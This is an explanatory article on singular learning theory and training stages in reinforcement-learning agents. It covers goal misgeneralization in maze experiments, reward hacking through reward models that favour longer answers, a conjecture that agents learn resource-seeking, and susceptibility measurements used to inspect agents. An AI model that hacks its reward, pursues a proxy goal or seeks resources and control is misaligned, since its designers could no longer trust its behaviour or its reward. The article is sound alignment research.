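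The saddle-to-saddle account explains stages without relying on minima. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a general version, which starts from the fact that any solution of a narrow network also exists in a wider network of the same design. An extra unit can copy an existing one and share its outgoing weight, which leaves the network's output unchanged. Such a point is usually a saddle, because the extra unit could lower the loss by computing something different. Training stays near the saddle until one more unit starts to compute something distinct, and then approaches the saddle of a network that is one unit wider. A "simple" solution here is one with few effective units, such as the filters of a convolutional network.

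A two-layer linear network that starts with small weights learns the strongest pattern in the data first, because its weights grow exponentially and grow fastest in that pattern's direction. If the weights start at size ε, then by the time that direction reaches a size of about 1, the next has reached only about ε^(1−s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the two patterns. With ε = 0.0001 and a second pattern half as strong as the first, this is 0.01, so the network has learned the first pattern but hardly begun to learn the second.

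This account is also incomplete. Zhang and colleagues study supervised learning with infinitely small steps, and they analyse the full dynamics only in two-layer networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) extends part of the analysis to deep networks, but only for the escape from the first saddle. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), no one has yet shown that the pattern continues through all of training in deeper networks. So neither account has a theorem that covers a 15-layer network trained by reward.

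The opposing staircases fit both accounts, so measuring the slope and curvature of the regret landscape at phase 2b checkpoints would better distinguish between them. If regret clearly decreases in some direction from a checkpoint, that would be evidence against the free energy formula's assumption of a local minimum. If the gradient there is also close to zero, that would suggest a saddle.

Another test is to change how the agent trains while keeping the regret landscape fixed. Under the saddle-to-saddle account, the stages depend on the training method. Zhang and colleagues find that the starting weights affect the number and length of the plateaus. The optimizer also matters. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that networks trained with Muon, a recent optimizer, learn features in parallel when each step uses all the data, and one after another when small batches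 make the gradient noisy.

Each phase would have the same λ and the same regret under any of these methods. Elliott and colleagues list only one optimizer and one learning rate, so their experiment can't show whether the mouse's stages would still appear with a different optimizer or learning rate. If the stages disappeared, that wouldn't refute the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which allows training to miss jumps that the posterior makes, but the hypothesis would no longer explain why the stages occur.

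## What do the findings mean for alignment, and can they help inspect agents?

Elliott and colleagues argue that the trade-off between regret and complexity bears directly on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. The few proofs that a training method produces a safe agent assume that training gets close enough to an optimal policy and that this policy is safe. The theory gives a reason why training might settle on a different policy.

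### The argument

Suppose the designers of an agent can tolerate a regret of up to δG. Elliott and colleagues call any policy with more regret than that "misaligned". By the free energy formula, the posterior can still favour a misaligned policy whose λ is lower than the optimal policy's by δλ, as long as

δλ > (n/log n) · δG

With a tolerated regret gap of 0.01, the misaligned policy's λ has to be lower by more than about 720 after a million trajectories, and by more than about 54,000 after a hundred million. More training therefore makes the problem less likely if the regret gap is fixed.

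Elliott and colleagues contrast two views of training. On the "standard view", which they admit is mostly implicit, later policies refine and add to earlier ones, and an agent that falls short of the optimum needs more compute or a better optimizer. On their "SLT-informed view", a later policy may run a different algorithm from an earlier one, and an agent may fall short because a simpler policy is the better choice, in the Bayesian sense, for the amount of data it has seen.

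The inequality doesn't imply that misaligned policies are simpler. If the intended behaviour has the lower λ, the same formula favours that behaviour. The definition of "misaligned" is also odd, because it depends only on regret during training. An agent that pursues the wrong goal but earns full reward in training counts as aligned, yet this is the case that worries many alignment researchers most.

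### Goal misgeneralization

In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 in modified video games and suggested a bias towards simplicity as the main cause. In their training levels, the intended goal and a proxy goal always called for the same behaviour.

The mouse experiment is a simplified version of one by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They built three gridworlds. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and in the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. They varied the fraction α of training levels that were "distinguishing", meaning that an agent could lose reward by pursuing the proxy goal.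 The tests used only distinguishing levels.

With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents in the corner maze and the key world pursued the proxy goal until α reached about 10%. In the dish world, 1% was enough to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in one of their games, but they didn't try smaller shares.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that this failure is possible whenever α is no larger than the shortfall from optimal return allowed in training. If returns lie between 0 and 1, an agent that fails on every distinguishing level loses at most α on average, so it still counts as nearly optimal. Their theorem doesn't determine which of the nearly optimal policies training will find, but SLT could, since it predicts a preference for the one with the lowest λ.

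How much data it takes to remove that preference depends on what the wrong goal costs in training. In the simplified experiment, a corner-running mouse (phase 2b) loses nothing when the cheese is in the corner, so its regret comes entirely from the fraction α of episodes with randomly placed cheese. Its regret is about 0.62α. Combining this with the estimated difference in λ of about 200 gives the critical data set size n* at each α, with β = 1:

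| Share of random placements (α) | Regret of the corner-runner | Critical data set size (n*) | Random placements among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.37 | 4,600 | 2,800 |
| 10% | 0.062 | 34,000 | 3,400 |
| 1% | 0.0062 | 425,000 | 4,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.00062 | 5.1 million | 5,100 |
| 0 | 0 | none | none |

These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured, and the formula has already predicted timing poorly in this gridworld. They also assume that the difference in λ does not change with α. The pattern is still informative. Making random placements ten times rarer raises n* slightly more than tenfold, because the learner needs a similar number of random placements in each case.

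At α = 0, no amount of data helps, because running to the corner and finding the cheese both have zero regret and only the λ log n term separates the two policies. Each further trajectory strengthens the preference for the simpler policy, so if running to the corner is simpler, more training of the same kind makes things worse.

Elliott and colleagues point out that their example agent would have been misaligned if training had stopped at step 2,000, when it still ran to the corner. But that agent was losing reward and later learned to find the cheese, so its misalignment is a milder problem than the one at α = 0, where the training reward doesn't show that anything is wrong.

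The results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues fit the pattern only loosely. Their agents failed when distinguishing levels were rare, as the theory predicts for a fixed amount of training. But if n* is roughly proportional to 1/α, much longer training should let agents cope with much rarer distinguishing levels, and in the dish world it helped only slightly.

Changing the training levels worked better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that search for levels where the agent has high regret and train it on those more often. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so it sees more of them. In the corner maze, all the methods prevented misgeneralization at α = 1%. The best method also edits levels to create similar ones. Given the exact highest possible return for each level, it worked in all three worlds at every positive α they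 tried, down to 0.001%.

Estimating regret from experience is harder. In the key world, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it estimated the best return from past attempts. At α = 0, the editing method could prevent misgeneralization only if its edits could create distinguishing levels, so someone has to make such levels reachable and supply the correct reward in them.

### Reward hacking and instrumental convergence

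Elliott and colleagues extend the argument to two other problems, but didn't test either extension.

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is measured. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons of answers. People often prefer longer answers or answers with lists, so a reward model can learn "longer is better" instead of learning to judge quality. If this simple rule fits the comparisons about as well as judging quality does, the supervised version of the free energy formula favours it. Training the language model against that reward then amplifies the bias.

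Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as resources or control. An agent trained in many environments could learn a separate strategy for each. Elliott and colleagues suggest that "acquire resources first" may be simpler to represent than all those strategies together, so the posterior might favour it even if its regret is higher. Nobody has measured λ for either kind of policy, so this is still a conjecture.

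Some work on reward hacking seems to suggest the opposite. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, under certain smoothness assumptions, sharp minima come with extra error in the reward model. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that reward hacking is closely associated with sharp minima. Sharp minima tend to have high LLC estimates, so hacking policies would look complex rather than simple.

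The two accounts can both be true because they concern different networks. The simplicity argument is mainly about why the reward model learns a crude rule, whereas the sharpness results are about the policy that exploits it. Sharpness is also different from λ. For example, the surfaces w² and 1,000w² have the same λ, although the second is much steeper.

Measuring the LLC of language models during reinforcement learning would help here, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published such measurements. Timaeus has trained language models of up to a billion parameters with reinforcement learning and uploaded them, so this work may be under way.

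### How susceptibilities work

So far the evidence from inside trained agents comes from the mouse. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) divided the mouse's network into six components: three convolutional blocks, two fully connected layers and a final layer that outputs the action probabilities. They then asked how each component's estimated complexity would change if training began slightly more often from a particular state.

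Let Λ be the distribution of starting states, and let s be one arrangement of mouse and cheese. Upweighting s by a small amount h gives

Λ_h = (1 − h)Λ + h·δ_s

where δ_s always starts the episode in s. This changes the regret of every policy slightly, and so it shifts the posterior towards parameters that do relatively well from s. The observable is the rise in regret when only the weights of one component C vary and the rest stay at their trained values. The susceptibility is the rate at which its posterior average changes:

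χ_C(s) = (1/nβ) · ∂/∂h E_h[rise in regret from varying C], at h = 0

A positive value means that starting from s more often would raise the component's estimated complexity, and a negative value means that doing so would lower it. Researchers can estimate the derivative without retraining the network, because it equals a covariance over the same kind of noisy samples used for the LLC. Each state gets six numbers, one per component, and states with similar numbers form clusters.

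### What the susceptibilities show in each phase

The patterns differ clearly between phases. The spreads below are average standard deviations across ten agents with α = 0.6.

| Stage | Components with most of the complexity | States that stand out | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | last two layers | mouse below the cheese, to its right, or both | 0.00035 |
| Phase 2b | convolutional blocks | the same | 0.0031 |
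| Start of phase 3 | convolutional blocks | the other directions form a second cluster | 0.0119 |
| End of phase 3 | convolutional blocks | the two clusters begin to merge | 0.0022 |

In phase 1 the mouse moves up or left whatever it sees, so it hardly needs its convolutional blocks. In phase 2b it has to see where the cheese is, and those blocks become the most complex part of the network.

The start of phase 3 is more surprising because the network still seems to treat two groups of states differently, even though the mouse now finds the cheese from any direction. One group is the states that the corner-running policy already handled well. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network keeps a simple routine from phase 2b for these states and adds a more complex one for the rest. That would partly support the "standard view", in which later policies add to earlier ones.

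Elliott and colleagues looked for a lasting trace of phase 2b by comparing 79 agents that went through it with 25 that skipped it. The two groups differed at the end of training, but the agents that skipped phase 2b had also spent longer in phase 3. When they compared the agents 6,000 steps after each one entered phase 3, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.15). The old routine may disappear quickly, or there may never have been one, so the experiment doesn't settle which view of training is right.

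### Testing the patterns

In one test, Elliott and colleagues removed a few states from training because they guessed that these states help the agent move from phase 2b to phase 3. The states had stood out in phase 1 even though the mouse got no reward in them. In these states, the cheese is next to the top-left corner and the mouse starts along the wall on the other side of the corner. For example, the cheese might be just below the corner and the mouse in the top row.

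Only 67 of 100 agents then reached phase 3 by the end of training, compared with 96 of 105 under normal training. Removing the mirror-image states near the opposite corner had little effect, with 89 of 100 agents still reaching phase 3, so the first set of states matters for the transition.

These states may matter for a simple reason. A corner-running mouse that starts in one of them ends up next to the cheese and keeps bumping into the wall until time runs out. One accidental step toward the cheese earns a reward, so these are probably the easiest states for learning that moving down or right can earn one. The mirror-image states don't put the mouse in this position, so the control doesn't rule out this explanation. Even so, the susceptibilities identified useful states before the policy used them.

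The other main test, activation steering, altered the network's activations while it ran. Elliott and colleagues recorded a layer's activations, moved the cheese to the opposite side of the mouse, and recorded them again. They then added a multiple of the difference to the original activations, increasing the multiple until the mouse no longer preferred to walk towards the cheese. If the network handles some directions with a more specialised routine, those directions should be harder to steer.

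They ran this test on agents trained with α = 1, for which the corner has no special value. Even so, 80 of 101 agents had one or two directions with unusually low susceptibilities early in training, and these directions differed between agents. In the second fully connected layer, the unusual directions were harder to steer in 76% of the agents tested (p = 3.3 × 10⁻⁹). The effect was absent in the second convolutional block and slightly reversed in the first.

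Training data could also determine which direction became unusual. When 30% of episodes started with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese and the rest were uniform, that direction alone was unusual in 77 of 100 agents, compared with about 15% under uniform training. So the clusters correspond to something in how the network works, but they don't capture all of it. With α = 0.5, two directions were harder to steer even in agents whose susceptibilities didn't indicate this.

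### Simplification after the policy settles

The late fall in the LLC estimate during phase 3 could reflect a simpler encoding of the same policy, or only the softmax becoming less sensitive. The susceptibilities give some support to the first explanation, because the distance between the two clusters shrinks during phase 3, even relative to the spread within each cluster. A uniform loss of sensitivity would shrink both in proportion, leaving their ratio unchanged. The evidence is moderate, as the ratio's rank correlation with training time averages −0.52, compared with −0.99 for the LLC estimate.

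In activation steering tests on the agents with α = 1, however, the directions that stood out early in phase 3 were still harder to steer at the end, by a larger margin than before. The network may get simpler in some respects but continue to respond differently to different directions. Elliott and colleagues say they can't yet explain this.

Curvature takes less compute to estimate than the LLC, and Ji and colleagues argue that researchers must compute both to learn whether SLT adds anything beyond curvature. In the mouse, the average rank correlation between the LLC estimate and total curvature during phase 3 was only 0.49, so the two measures are not interchangeable here, though some of the disagreement may come from noise in the curvature estimates.

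### Limits as an inspection tool

Susceptibilities revealed differences between states that the mouse's behaviour didn't show. This is useful for an inspection tool, but it is much less than detecting a wrong goal. Researchers can test whether a mouse seeks the corner or the cheese by moving the cheese. An alignment tool would have to work when nobody knows which situation to try, and nobody has tested susceptibilities in that setting.

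The method also benefits from a small, deterministic gridworld, where regret can be calculated exactly. In a larger environment, researchers would have to sample starting states and estimate regret by running the agent many times. Elliott and colleagues didn't systematically check how much their clusters depend on the sampler's settings. They propose applying the method to language models trained on human feedback, but expect to need a substitute for regret that takes less compute.

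### Patterning

Susceptibilities predict how a change in the data will affect a network's internal structure. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run this prediction backwards to choose the data. If χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, dh a small change in the data and dμ the resulting change in the measured structure, then

dμ = χ · dh, and so dh = χ† · dμ

Here χ† is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix. It gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired change in structure. If no change in the data does so exactly, it gives the smallest one that comes closest.

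Wang and Murfet first tried this on a language model with three million parameters. Such models usually form an induction circuit, which continues a repeated phrase by copying what followed it earlier. They used susceptibilities to find the words that most engage this circuit, then changed how much those words counted in training. Giving the words zero weight almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, while doubling or quadrupling their weight made it form sooner.

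Their other experiment is closer to goal misgeneralization. Small transformers were trained to classify strings of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data contained no strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as "))((", so a network could get every training example right by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts. This is the supervised counterpart of α = 0, because the wrong rule produces no training errors.

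Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise one solution's LLC more than the other's. Adding strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses made the nesting solution more complex, and all 100 retrained networks learned to count. Both rules classify these strings correctly, so the added data did not directly reward one rule over the other.

Pushing networks towards the nesting rule was harder. Average accuracy on the strings missing from training rose from 31% to 50%, while a network that checks nesting would score near 100%. Wang and Murfet had meant the new data to make counting more complex, but it lowered the LLC of both solutions, with a larger drop for nesting.

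This is promising because it changed how networks generalize without showing them any examples on which the two rules disagree. However, Wang and Murfet chose the added data by comparing networks that already used each rule, and they identified those networks by testing them on the missing strings. Someone who could run that test could also add the strings to the training data. The measurements also take a lot of computation, about 500 times as much as training in the case of the language model.

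Patterning has so far been tried on agents only informally. Elliott and colleagues used the mouse's susceptibilities to calculate a new distribution of starting states, intended to change how the two clusters form in phase 3, and trained agents on it. The results weren't clear enough to pursue. For now, the regret-based methods of Abdel Sadek and colleagues are the better-tested way to choose an agent's training levels, and they don't require measuring the network's internal structure.
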